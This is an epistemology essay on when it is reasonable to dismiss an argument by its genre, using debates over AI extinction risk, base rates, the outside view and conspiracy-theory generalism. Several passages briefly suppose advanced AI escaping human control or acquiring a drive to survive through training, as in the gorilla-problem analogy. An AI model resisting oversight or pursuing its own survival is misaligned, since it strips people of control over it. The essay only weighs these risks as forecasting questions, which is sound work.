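# When It Is Justified to Reject an Argument by Its Genre: The Case of AI Risk

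## What it means to reject an argument by its genre

Rejecting an argument by its genre means declining to read it, or to be persuaded by it, because of the class of arguments it belongs to. A genre is any class that a person can recognise by topic, form, source or style before checking the argument's premises, such as prophecies of doom or manufacturers' assurances that their products are harmless. Everyone rejects some arguments this way because nobody has time to read them all, but it is less clear when doing so is reasonable. The question matters in practice in the debate over AI risk arguments, meaning arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

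In a typical exchange from September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as Constantin reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, replied to figures of this sort that "such extravagant concerns are hardly new". He recalled the British prime minister who expected the next war after 1918 to wipe out European civilisation, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 thought a nuclear world war unavoidable. Later alarms concerned Japan, China and terrorism, and as those subsided, according to Mueller, the alarmists were left with AI. His post treats such forecasts as more end-of-the-world predictions and does not discuss Hubinger's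 reasons for his estimate.

What has someone who replies like this actually done?

### Four acts that look alike

Someone who rejects an argument by its genre may only be explaining why they won't read it. They are then claiming that reading it isn't worth their time, which leaves open whether the argument is true. This claim needs little support. It holds if reading the argument would probably not change what they believe or do enough to justify the time. A physics lecturer can decide on these grounds not to read a fortieth design for a perpetual-motion machine.

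A reader may follow every step of an argument, find no mistake, and still not update on it, meaning that she holds the same belief with the same confidence as before. For this to be reasonable, she needs some reason to think that arguments of this kind would look about as good to her if they were wrong. That is a claim about her own judgement as well as about the genre, and it may be false.

Giving an argument a low starting probability because of its genre is justified only if similar claims or arguments have seldom turned out right. The low probability is a defeasible presumption, meaning that specific evidence can overturn it, so someone who starts there can still read the argument carefully and be persuaded.

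Claiming that an argument's conclusion is false needs the most support, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A man who predicts rain from the ache in his knee has a bad argument, but it may rain anyway. To say that AI will not cause a catastrophe, a person needs either evidence about AI or a record of past cases so uniform and so similar that an exception is very unlikely. Mueller does not make this claim, but Donald Trump did three days later, when he called the AI warnings more of a hoax than climate change in a post that Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reprints.

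Strictly, only declining to read an argument and declining to update on it count as rejecting it by genre. People usually justify these acts by citing a low starting probability, and they often end up flatly denying the conclusion without noticing. Much of the confusion comes from treating support for a weak act as support for a stronger one. For example, a critic may fairly show that a book was not worth his time and later believe that he refuted it.

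### What a genre does to the odds

Putting the reasoning behind a low starting probability in numbers requires a few terms. Logicians call an argument sound when its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. Klement (2002) stresses in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that soundness does not depend on anything else, such as who makes the argument or why. Arguments about risk rarely prove their conclusions, so it is more useful to call them sound if their premises are true and support the conclusion.

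A base rate is the share of a class that has some property, here the share of a genre's arguments that are sound. The reference class is the set of past cases from which someone calculates that share. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign supports a claim, by how many times as often the sign appears when the claim is true as when it is false. If dark clouds come before 80% of wet afternoons and 20% of dry ones, the likelihood ratio of dark clouds for rain is 4.

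Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, joins these together. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance for a claim set against the chance against it, so that a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a genre contains 1,000 arguments, of which 10 are sound. A reader finds 90% of the sound arguments and 30% of the unsound ones convincing. That is 9 sound arguments and 297 unsound ones, so about 3% of the 306 arguments she finds convincing are sound. The rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 3 (90% divided by 30%) gives odds of 3 to 99, or 1 to 33.

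So a reader who finds an argument in this genre convincing, and cannot find a mistake in it, should still expect it to be unsound. This is the best case for rejection by genre. It does not depend on laziness or prejudice, though it does depend heavily on the numbers.

| Sound arguments per 1,000 | Sound ones that convince | Unsound ones that convince | Convincing arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
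| 10 | 90% | 30% | 9 of 306 (3%) |
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 of about 19 (48%) |
| 100 | 90% | 30% | 90 of 360 (25%) |
| 500 | 90% | 30% | 450 of 600 (75%) |

With 30% in both columns, the reader learns nothing from being convinced. Not updating at all is exactly right only in this case. For the original reader, an argument's odds triple if it convinces her, and its chance drops to 1 in 694 if it doesn't. Whether a move from 1% to 3% is worth an afternoon of her time depends on what she would do differently at 3%, which for some subjects may be a great deal. Real readers may not tell good arguments from bad ones as well as she does.

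The starting odds of 1 to 99 in the example already reflect the genre's poor record, so a reader who reaches 3% after finishing the argument and then lowers that figure because the argument sounds like a doomsday prophecy counts the record twice. The 3% is also only the chance that this argument is sound. Its conclusion may be more likely to be true, since another argument for it could be sound or it could be true by luck.

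### The inside view and the outside view

The figure of 10 in 1,000 in the example was made up. In practice someone has to find it by looking at past cases, which people are reluctant to do. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. They distinguished the inside view, in which a person works from the details of the case and imagines how it will unfold, from the outside view, in which a person sets the details aside, finds similar cases and asks how those ended. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo calls the inside view the natural way to think. He says people start on the problem and build up the case, in business often in a spreadsheet.

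Their best-known example is a failure of Kahneman's own. In 1976 he was on a team writing a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development, how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had eventually given up and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had all taken between seven and ten years.

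Kahneman then asked whether anything made this team better than the others. Fox could think of nothing and rated it slightly below average. Nobody disputed the figures, but the team set the forecast aside and finished some eight years later, according to Kahneman and Lovallo. Collins adds in *The outside view* that nobody ever used the textbook, and that Fox had given an estimate much like everyone else's only moments before he gave these figures. He knew of the relevant cases but did not consider them until somebody asked.

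These people were forecasting how long a familiar sort of project, their own, would take, and the past cases had known endings. The error that Kahneman and Lovallo meant to explain was optimism about plans. A warning that AI may end civilisation is a forecast of something that has never happened, usually made by people who would rather it did not. The story gives no direct evidence about how well past cases predict events of that kind. The two cases are connected because a detailed scenario can feel more probable than it should. That is a real worry about AI risk arguments, many of which consist of scenarios, but applying the lesson to them requires a separate argument.

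People who cite the story also tend to leave out Kahneman's second question. Fox's statistics settled the matter only because he could see no relevant difference between this team and the others. If he had known of one, a reasonable forecaster would have had to adjust the estimate. In his reply to the AI warnings, Mueller lists past cases but does not ask whether AI differs from poison gas or Soviet missiles in a way that bears on the outcome. Even Fox's figures were one man's recollections, given on the spot.

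The vocabulary has since spread well beyond forecasting. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a topic page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that some writers now use "outside view" to mean giving weight to other people's conclusions or looking at a problem from a third-person standpoint. Both may be sensible, but neither produces a base rate.

### Why origin proves nothing and can still be evidence

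A defender of the rejected argument can reply that judging an argument by its type or source is a well-known fallacy. The genetic fallacy is the error of judging a belief by how it arose. Ad hominem arguments appeal to facts about the person making the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists three versions: attacking the arguer's character, alleging self-interest, and pointing out that the arguer does not follow their own advice. Its example of alleged self-interest is an industrialist's study finding that pollution from his factories is within the law. The study may be correct even though it serves his interests.

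These objections are right if the argument is meant as a deduction. Knowing that a claim is a doomsday prediction, or that its author profits from it, doesn't establish with certainty whether it is true. But people seldom reason that way. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) describe a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If a critic defines a fallacy as a deductive error, the reasoning is plainly bad, but almost nobody outside a textbook commits it. If the critic loosens the definition to cover what people really say, that a claim's origin makes it more or less plausible, examples are everywhere, but many of them are good inferences.

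They illustrate this with the fallacy of inferring that one thing caused another because it came first. A man takes a homeopathic pill, recovers three days later and credits the pill. Another eats a wild mushroom, feels sick within hours and blames the mushroom. The two inferences have the same form, but the second is sensible because mushrooms are known to contain toxins. It would be weaker if the man were also on an aeroplane and prone to airsickness. The strength of each inference depends on background probabilities, which the name of the fallacy does not provide. Likewise, the label "doomsday prediction" cannot prove an argument wrong, and how strongly it counts as evidence against one depends on probabilities that the label does not supply.

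Likelihood ratios can show how much an argument's origin should count. Suppose the industrialist would publish a reassuring study in 90% of cases where his factory complied with the law and in 60% of cases where it did not. The study then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence in his favour. If an inspector would report compliance in 90% of cases where the factory complied and 10% of cases where it did not, the inspector's report would have a ratio of 9. The industrialist's self-interest makes his study much weaker evidence of compliance, but it does not make the study evidence of pollution.

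Klement makes the same distinction without the arithmetic. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. Learning that someone got a belief from one may show that the belief is unjustified, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false. There would be such a reason only if the belief came from what Klement calls an anti-reliable process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks such processes are rare.

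One of his exceptions, an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about a person's life, resembles the prophet of doom. Nearly all of her predictions will be false, but only because detailed predictions about anyone's life nearly always are. If she predicts a broken wrist in Lisbon next March, the broken wrist is exactly as unlikely as it was before she spoke. Similarly, a long run of failed prophecies can justify a low starting probability for the next one, but it does not make the next prophecy evidence that everyone is safe.

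How much a claim's origin matters also depends on what other evidence there is. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls that Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, which the tobacco industry later used as an argument against such bans. The ban's origin was irrelevant because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking kills. With Ouija boards, however, the moving cup was itself the evidence for spirits, so little remained to support that belief once psychologists had shown that the sitters move the cup themselves, through tiny muscle movements they are unaware of.

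Whether it is fair to judge an AI risk argument by its source depends on why a particular person believes it. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that commentators in 2026 hardly questioned where the extinction warnings came from and assumed that those who build the technology must know best. If someone believed the warnings for that reason, it is fair to examine their source, and a poor forecasting record among AI developers would be a reason to believe the warnings less. That record would have no bearing on an argument whose premises the reader had been able to check herself.

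## Defining the class without deciding the question by definition

We have to say which arguments belong to a genre before we can count how often they turned out to be sound. Many genre names make this difficult because they already contain a verdict. If "hype" means exaggerated claims, then someone who calls a forecast hype is calling it exaggerated without giving a reason. Philosophers have discussed this problem most fully for conspiracy theories, which people routinely dismiss as a class.

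Taylor and Buenting (2010), in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*, named the two sides of the debate. They defined generalism as the view that one can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones. Particularists deny this and judge each theory on its own evidence. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, put most philosophers working on the topic in the particularist camp and found hardly anyone who accepts the name generalist. Those who come closest defend a milder view, usually a defeasible presumption against conspiracy theories of a certain kind.

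### The case for judging each theory separately

Particularists point out that Roman senators plotted in secret to kill Julius Caesar, as Al-Qaeda did to attack the United States on 11 September 2001. Most particularists count any explanation that cites a conspiracy as a conspiracy theory, so by their definition everyone who has read some history believes several. *Some problems with particularism* (Harris 2022) quotes Charles Pigden, one of the first particularists, who calls suspicion of conspiracy theories as such an "idiotic superstition". It also quotes David Coady's warning that people who are too unwilling to believe in conspiracies make them easier to hide. Before Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013, for instance, people regarded the claim that the US National Security Agency was collecting mass data on American citizens as a conspiracy theory.

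Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, complains that generalism "tells us what to think before we've thought about it". The complaint is fair against people who judge a theory by its label alone. But any starting probability also gives us a view before we examine the case. A doctor who knows that a disease is rare begins by doubting that her patient has it, and nobody objects as long as she then looks at the test results.

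### Harris's argument from the record of false theories

Harris, who makes the most careful case for the other side, begins by rejecting the broad definition of "conspiracy theory" that most particularists use. It covers the standard account of 11 September, which describes a conspiracy but which hardly anyone calls a conspiracy theory. People want to know whether to believe the theories that do go by that name, so using a definition that includes very different ones changes the subject.

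He also rejects pejorative definitions, which build some defect into the meaning of "conspiracy theory". If conspiracy theories were false by definition, we would have to find out whether a theory was false before we could classify it, and by then the classification would be useless. Defining them as theories without evidence is little better, because when a conspiracy is real, the conspirators normally have evidence of it. Such a definition would also settle by stipulation whether it is ever rational to believe a conspiracy theory, which seems open to sensible debate.

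Harris defines a conspiracy theory as a theory that alleges a conspiracy and conflicts with the consensus of the relevant epistemic authorities, roughly the recognised experts. He deliberately identifies these authorities by their credentials and positions rather than their reliability. Someone who distrusts every structural engineer can therefore still agree that structural engineers reject the theory that explosives brought down the Twin Towers. A theory can also enter or leave the class as expert opinion changes, as the one about the National Security Agency did.

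Harris then separates two claims that particularists tend to treat as one. He accepts weak particularism, the claim that a conspiracy theory should be assessed on the evidence for and against it. Strong particularism adds that there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class. Harris offers two inductions, or inferences from past cases to new ones. The first is an argument against strong particularism, and the second gives a reason for caution in applying even the weak kind.

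The inductive argument against strong particularism is that past conspiracy theories have been overwhelmingly false, and there is little reason to think that current ones are true more often, so a new one is probably false before anyone looks at its details. Harris admits that nobody can count conspiracy theories exactly, but argues from their sheer number. For example, while the cargo ship *Ever Given* was blocking the Suez Canal in 2021, several theories linked it to Hillary Clinton. When Donald Trump gave his farewell address in front of 17 flags, some QAnon followers took the number as a signal, because Q is the seventeenth letter of the alphabet. Many theories also contradict one another, so most of those must be false.

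Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, objects to the sample that generalists use. People know that the familiar examples are false because somebody investigated them, and generalists then extend that result to theories nobody has investigated. The objection counts against Harris's list of absurd examples, which he did not draw at random. It is weaker against his point about contradictory theories, which holds whether or not anyone has investigated them.

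But when theories contradict each other, the base rate of truth for individual theories can be low even if one of them is very probably true. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, cites a 2013 Gallup poll in which 61% of Americans thought that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone in killing President Kennedy. Their suspects included the Mafia, the federal government, the CIA, Cuba and the Soviet Union. Suppose there are eight theories, each blaming a different group acting by itself. At least seven of them are false, even if it is certain that some group was behind the killing. The same goes for any genre of detailed, competing accounts of how something might happen, including scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe. A critic can have good grounds for doubting each scenario and still have shown little about how likely such a catastrophe is.

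Harris also argues by induction that fitting the evidence is a poor sign that a conspiracy theory is true. People usually defend a conspiracy theory by showing that it fits the facts, including some that the official account leaves unexplained. But most false conspiracy theories fit the facts too, because their defenders can explain away unfavourable ones by saying that the conspirators planted false evidence or that the critics may be in on the plot.

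Harris models this on an argument by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who pointed to past scientific theories that were successful but false. Peter Lewis objected that even a good test produces many false positives when nearly all the theories tested are false. Harris thinks this defence does not work for conspiracy theories, because so few of the false ones fail the test.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 theories are true and that all 10 fit the evidence. If 5% of the false theories also fit, about 50 false theories pass along with the 10 true ones, and a theory that fits has a 17% chance of being true. Fit is a good test in this case, with a likelihood ratio of 20, even though most of the theories that pass are false. If 95% of the false theories fit, about 940 of them pass and the chance stays at about 1%, so a reader learns almost nothing from seeing that a theory fits.

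Boudry makes a similar point about the mere existence of a conspiracy allegation. He explains that anyone can produce one about any event by calling the official account a cover-up, finding somebody who benefited, attributing missing evidence to the conspirators' skill and accusing critics of complicity. This works even when the official account already describes a conspiracy, as in the theory that Nixon's enemies staged the Watergate break-in to remove him. Since people will allege a hidden plot after nearly every major event, whether or not there was one, the allegation is hardly evidence of a plot. Like the astrologer's predictions, it gives no reason to lower the probability either.

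Harris concludes from the record that a conspiracy theory deserves a low starting probability, which further evidence can override. He concludes from the other induction only that a reader should not be too quick to accept a conspiracy theory on the ground that it fits the evidence. He does not conclude that believing one is always irrational or that nobody should investigate them. He also does not assume that experts are reliable in general, and compares them to nutrition scientists, whose advice keeps changing. A person can reasonably decline to take their claims on trust and still treat their rejection of a claim as a strong reason to doubt it, provided that nobody else is better placed to know.

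His two inductions are in some tension. A presumption is defeasible only if something could defeat it, and it is unclear what could if nearly every conspiracy theory can accommodate the evidence. Harris suggests that there may be limits on how people can legitimately interpret expert testimony, but he does not work them out. Boudry has a more useful answer. Real events leave many separate traces, so a conspirator who wipes away a fingerprint still leaves the phone records. By the evening of 11 September the director of the CIA could tell the president that Al-Qaeda was responsible, and later evidence from many sources supported this. Independent traces of this sort could overturn a low starting probability, but merely fitting a story to the known facts could not. If years of open and diligent investigation turn up no such traces, their absence counts against the theory.

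### Whether the definition does all the work

Boudry and Napolitano think that either side can win this debate by choosing its definition. Particularism is trivially true if a conspiracy theory is any theory about a secret plot, because some plots are well documented, and generalism is trivially true if the theory must also be irrational. Two people could agree about which theories are credible and which deserve investigation, and still take opposite sides because they define "conspiracy theory" differently. Boudry and Napolitano would rather ask whether the bad theories share faults. They use "lumpers" for people who expect shared faults and "splitters" for people who concentrate on the differences.

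Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply that particularists argue for their definition rather than stipulate it. Someone who wants to find out what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories cannot start by assuming that something is. Dentith and Tsapos add that some particularists, including Coady and Kurtis Hagen, count a theory as a conspiracy theory only if it contradicts an official account, and still see no justification for dismissing such theories as a class.

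The example of Coady and Hagen is the stronger part of this reply. A definition can have excellent arguments behind it and still settle the question in advance. But Coady, Hagen and Harris use fairly similar definitions and disagree about what follows, so they disagree about more than words.

Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, accept that the dispute is merely verbal as it stands and try to revive it by asking what "conspiracy theory" ordinarily means. They propose that, on the best definition, the testimony of epistemic superiors (people better placed to know) undermines conspiracy theories, which implies that generalism is true. They argue for this definition, but it still partly decides the question, because being undermined is already a fault. The reader of a particular theory also still has to work out whether the people who reject it really are better placed to know.

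Ross (2023) faces the same difficulty more openly in *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand*. He invents the term "contrarian conspiracy theory" for one that conflicts with testimony from a reliable source, and argues that laypeople may often reject such a theory even if they cannot answer its arguments. That seems right for someone with good reason to trust the source. But someone who doubts the source will not agree that the theory belongs to the class, though she could under Harris's definition.

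One also risks defining the class so that it covers only one's opponents. Shields (2022), in *Rethinking conspiracy theories*, complains that generalists concentrate on theories from outside a society's dominant institutions and neglect those from inside. Boudry mentions in a footnote that the Bush administration tried to implicate Saddam Hussein in the attacks of 11 September, an allegation that a class made up of internet rumours would leave out.

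### Narrower classes marked by particular faults

One response is to replace the whole class with smaller ones. Stokes (2018), in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, agrees that strict generalism fails, but treats conspiracy theorising as a social practice whose history and stock explanations give defeasible reasons to reject at least some types of claim. A good example is the claim that a government staged a terrorist attack and blamed somebody else, which Boudry says now follows every attack, often within hours. Stokes also considers the moral harm that accusations of conspiracy can do to innocent people.

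Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, picks out four features. He thinks it is a mistake to believe a theory that has any of them unless there is enough evidence to outweigh it:

- The theory contradicts an official account that has good support from recognised experts.
- Most of the relevant experts hold a view incompatible with it, having reached that view independently. An expert who merely defers to another does not count separately.
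- Its defenders always answer counterevidence by adjusting the theory or their background assumptions, and never derive a new prediction from the adjustment that someone could check.
- It explains events by attributing motives and abilities to people about whom little is known, so that some attribution will always fit.

Noordhof defines these features without assuming that believing the theory is a mistake. For instance, scientists also adjust theories to save them, but they then look for evidence that would show whether the adjustment was right. He also accepts that a theory with all four features may be true, and that a person may give it some probability without believing it. He drops the objection from official accounts when a government controls who counts as an expert.

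Some of his features are easier for a reader to check than others. She can find out what experts think of a book without reading it, but she usually has to read some of it to see how the author handles counterevidence. So expert rejection can be a reason not to read the book, while evasive treatment of counterevidence is more often a reason not to change her mind after reading it. Where experts are divided, as they are over AI risk, the features about expert opinion do not single out either side.

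### How much a mild presumption permits

In a July 2026 talk, Dentith and Pigden (2026) argued that defeasible generalism is much weaker than its defenders make it appear. If it is only a view about what to think before considering a theory's merits, they argued, it cannot also justify the dismissive attitude that Harris says he vindicates "at least to some degree", and any version strong enough to justify that attitude is false.

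They are right that a low starting probability does not entitle anyone to ignore strong evidence. But how far a reader may rely on a presumption depends on how low that probability is. A reader who declines to examine any theory in the class will very rarely miss a true one if one in a million is true, but will miss them regularly if one in ten is. Either figure is consistent with most theories in the class being false, and Harris does not give one of his own. One can therefore escape the dilemma, but only with at least a rough count of how many theories in the class are true.

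Dentith's own compromise has a similar weakness. They suggest adding "some" to generalist claims so that particularists can accept them. For example, a generalist would claim that only some conspiracy theories defy the experts in a problematic way. But "some" could mean 2% or 99%, and someone deciding whether to read the next theory needs to know which.

### A rule for choosing labels

The debate supports the practical rule that a person must be able to tell whether an argument belongs to the class without knowing whether the argument is true. Harris proposes nearly the same rule for conspiracy theories, saying that people may dispute whether a conspiracy theory is true but should not generally have to dispute whether it is one. A quick check is whether someone who accepts the argument would agree that it belongs to the class.

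The label's meaning also has to stay fixed. In a note appended to Dentith and Tsapos's reply, Hagen observes that people who use "conspiracy theory" derisively seldom say what they mean by it. This lets them call a theory a conspiracy theory because it alleges a plot, then dismiss it because conspiracy theories are baseless. People can equivocate in the same way with other labels.

"Doomerism" can mean believing that a catastrophe is likely, feeling hopeless about the future, or exaggerating a danger. Anyone can check whether Evan Hubinger believes that the risk from AI exceeds 10%, but people need their own estimate of the risk to judge whether he exaggerates it. The label "arguments that the chance of an AI catastrophe exceeds 10%" is clumsier, but he and his critics could apply it in the same way.

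"Hype" ordinarily means exaggerated claims, so calling a forecast hype already assumes that it is exaggerated. A reader who distrusts what AI companies say about their products can instead use the class of capability forecasts by companies that sell AI. Some of those forecasts may have been accurate, and she could find out how many were.

"Denialism" usually means refusing to accept what the evidence has established. The word suits Holocaust denial because the evidence for the Holocaust is overwhelming and doesn't depend on the label. Calling someone who doubts AI risk a denialist assumes that the evidence has already established a large risk, which the sceptic disputes. Boudry notices the same problem with "conspiracy denialism", a term proposed for undue suspicion of conspiracy theories. An antisemite could use such a term against people who doubt that Jews are plotting to dominate the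 world. A reader can, by contrast, identify the class "manufacturers' arguments that their own products are safe" before she knows whether the products are safe.

The label "predictions of human extinction" passes, since a reader can recognise one from its conclusion alone. But someone using the label still has to decide whether it covers warnings about what will happen unless governments act, and whether it covers estimates of probability. A list of prophets who said that the world would end on a certain date contains neither. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade could belong in the same class only under a wider definition, and then the critic could no longer count every year of human survival as a failed prediction, because surviving a year does not refute an estimate of that kind.

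## Choosing the cases to compare with

Even when both sides can apply a label, they still have to choose which past cases to count. Hubinger's estimate is a prediction of human extinction, a specialist's warning about his own field, and a forecast by an employee of a company that sells the technology. These classes have different track records, so a critic's choice among them largely determines the answer.

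Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the data determines which class is the right one to use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Ten of the thousand are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the Scouts.

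The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This rules out the crowd, but it doesn't help us choose between Scouts and Canadians because neither group contains the other. The narrowest class, Canadian former Scouts, contains only Alfred. Insurers face the same difficulty with every customer. If they compare Alice only with people who match her in every respect, they have nobody to compare her with. As they ignore more of her characteristics, they get more cases, but those cases resemble her less.

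The totals in the puzzle show that Alfred paid, although one of the three base rates made that look very unlikely. If he hadn't, then 9 other Scouts and 2 other Canadians would have paid, which makes 11 people, but only 10 paid. (If 12 people had paid, the totals wouldn't settle whether he did.) Sometimes working through the details of a case removes the need to choose a reference class.

The reference class problem arises for anyone who defines probability as a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the other main theories of probability have it as well, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. A critic can say that his low probability for an AI catastrophe is just his own degree of belief, but if he wants other people to share it, he has to explain why he classified the case as he did.

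### Six classes for AI risk

Mueller's list of earlier alarms puts AI risk arguments in the class of failed predictions of doom, which suggests that an AI catastrophe won't happen either. There is some reason to think this class is relevant, since people are plainly drawn to stories about the end of the world. But the class is very mixed. A preacher who finds a date in scripture has no account of how the world will end, whereas Morgenthau was worried about weapons that existed and that governments had threatened to use. Including only failed predictions also selects cases by their outcome. A fair class would include every prediction of this sort, whether or not it came true.

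In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen compared fears about AI to earlier moral panics over new technology, from electric lighting to the internet. The comparison implies that the fear will fade and the technology will turn out to be mostly good. But calling a fear a "panic", like calling a claim "hype", already judges it to be exaggerated. A neutral class would be widespread public alarm about a new technology, including the justified alarm over leaded petrol in the 1920s. Most of these alarms were also about health, jobs or morals, and few came from the people building the technology.

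Comparing AI risk with specialists' warnings about their own fields makes it look more serious. In *Warnings* (2017), the former US security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy studied experts who had foreseen disasters, such as the flooding of New Orleans, but had been ignored by the authorities. They then asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the 2000s, might be another. Because they chose their past cases from disasters that had happened, they left out specialists who warned of disasters that never came. The cases also differ because an engineer who worries about a levee knows of other levees that broke, while nobody has seen an AI system take control of a country.

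In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They count electricity as normal too, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings to suit the motors. If AI belongs in this class, there will be accidents, misuse and upheaval, but people will have time to respond and will stay in control.

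The obvious difference is that electricity cannot pursue a goal or do research into better electricity. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than the history of electricity would suggest, and that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up their own development. Both sides then have to argue about how AI develops and spreads, which is a better dispute than whether AI is "normal" because they can find evidence about it.

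The economist Robin Hanson compares AI to past jumps in economic growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause. But this class contains only two jumps, and it provides little direct evidence about extinction. Humanity survived both, though farmers displaced most foragers.

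The most alarming comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans do. By analogy, people who build machines more capable than themselves may lose control of their own future. But gorillas did not design humans, test them or decide whether to keep developing them. Natural selection also gave humans a drive to survive and spread, which engineers would not choose to build into a machine. Researchers on AI risk disagree about whether training could produce such a drive anyway, and this is one of their main disagreements.

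There are hundreds of recorded prophecies of doom and perhaps two dozen general-purpose technologies, but only two jumps in growth and one species that came to dominate all the others. Anyone who thinks that AI's ability to reason and act is what matters will therefore have almost no cases to compare it with, which is an extreme form of the insurer's difficulty.

Roth and Tolbert explain why more data would help the insurer but not us. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and they often disagree. A statistician can collect all the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second. Say there are 1,000 of them, and their average risk is 30% according to the first model and 10% according to the second. Whatever share of them return, at least one model must be off by 10 percentage points or more. If 12% return, the first model is off by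 18 points, and the statistician can correct it and look for the next disagreement.

Roth and Tolbert show that this process ends quickly and produces two models that are at least as accurate as before and seldom disagree by much. They estimate that about 34,000 records could bring two reasonably good models to within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. Both models could still be wrong about Alice, and no amount of this kind of data can settle an individual case.

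Human extinction from AI is a single case, so we have no set of past AI catastrophes on which to test Mueller's class against Russell's. But some parts of the question involve events that have happened many times. Firms have adopted many technologies, and engineers have often missed faults that appeared only after a product was in use. Base rates for these parts are easier to defend than a base rate for the whole question.

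### What people mean by "the outside view"

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the looser uses of the term "outside view". Someone had told him that because nobody has seen an AI take-off (a rapid rise to far greater abilities), any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many take-offs to learn from.

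He calls the original method reference class forecasting. From memory of many conversations, he listed other things that people now call taking the outside view. They extend a trend, average the results of several methods, defer to experts, or adjust their estimate for a suspected bias. Some start from a gut feeling that the event is improbable, or distrust an idea because it sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult. He put one well-known model of AI timelines on both his outside-view and inside-view lists because people had described it both ways.

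Kokotajlo had no objection to most of these methods and thought even distrust of weird ideas was sometimes useful. He objected that calling them all "the outside view" gave them the good reputation of reference class forecasting, which has evidence behind it. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class, and he proposed that people drop it and name the method they were using. It is useful to ask the same of someone who rejects AI risk arguments "on the outside view", because the critic may have counted the cases in a reference class or may only mean that the arguments sound strange.

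Commenters on the post disagreed about the remedy. Yudkowsky predicted that people would pick a class that gave the answer they wanted and call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". He proposed treating the reasoning as only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. By this test, Narayanan and Kapoor have a reference class only if AI differs from electricity no more than electricity differs from, say, the internet, which is roughly what they and their critics dispute. Russell's comparison is an analogy because it uses a single case, so there are no differences among members to compare against. An analogy can still be informative, but it does not provide a frequency.

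Another commenter had seldom found the term confusing and thought that people should just say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". He also thought that the methods on the list were related, because most of them rely on how similar cases turned out and not on a theory of what causes what. Even distrust of weird ideas can work like this. If a stranger's flyer claims that the government is hoarding entangled particles that treat cancer, you can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because nearly all such claims on flyers are false. That seems right about flyers, but a reader who dismisses a computer scientist's book in the same way has to show that it belongs in the same class as the flyers.

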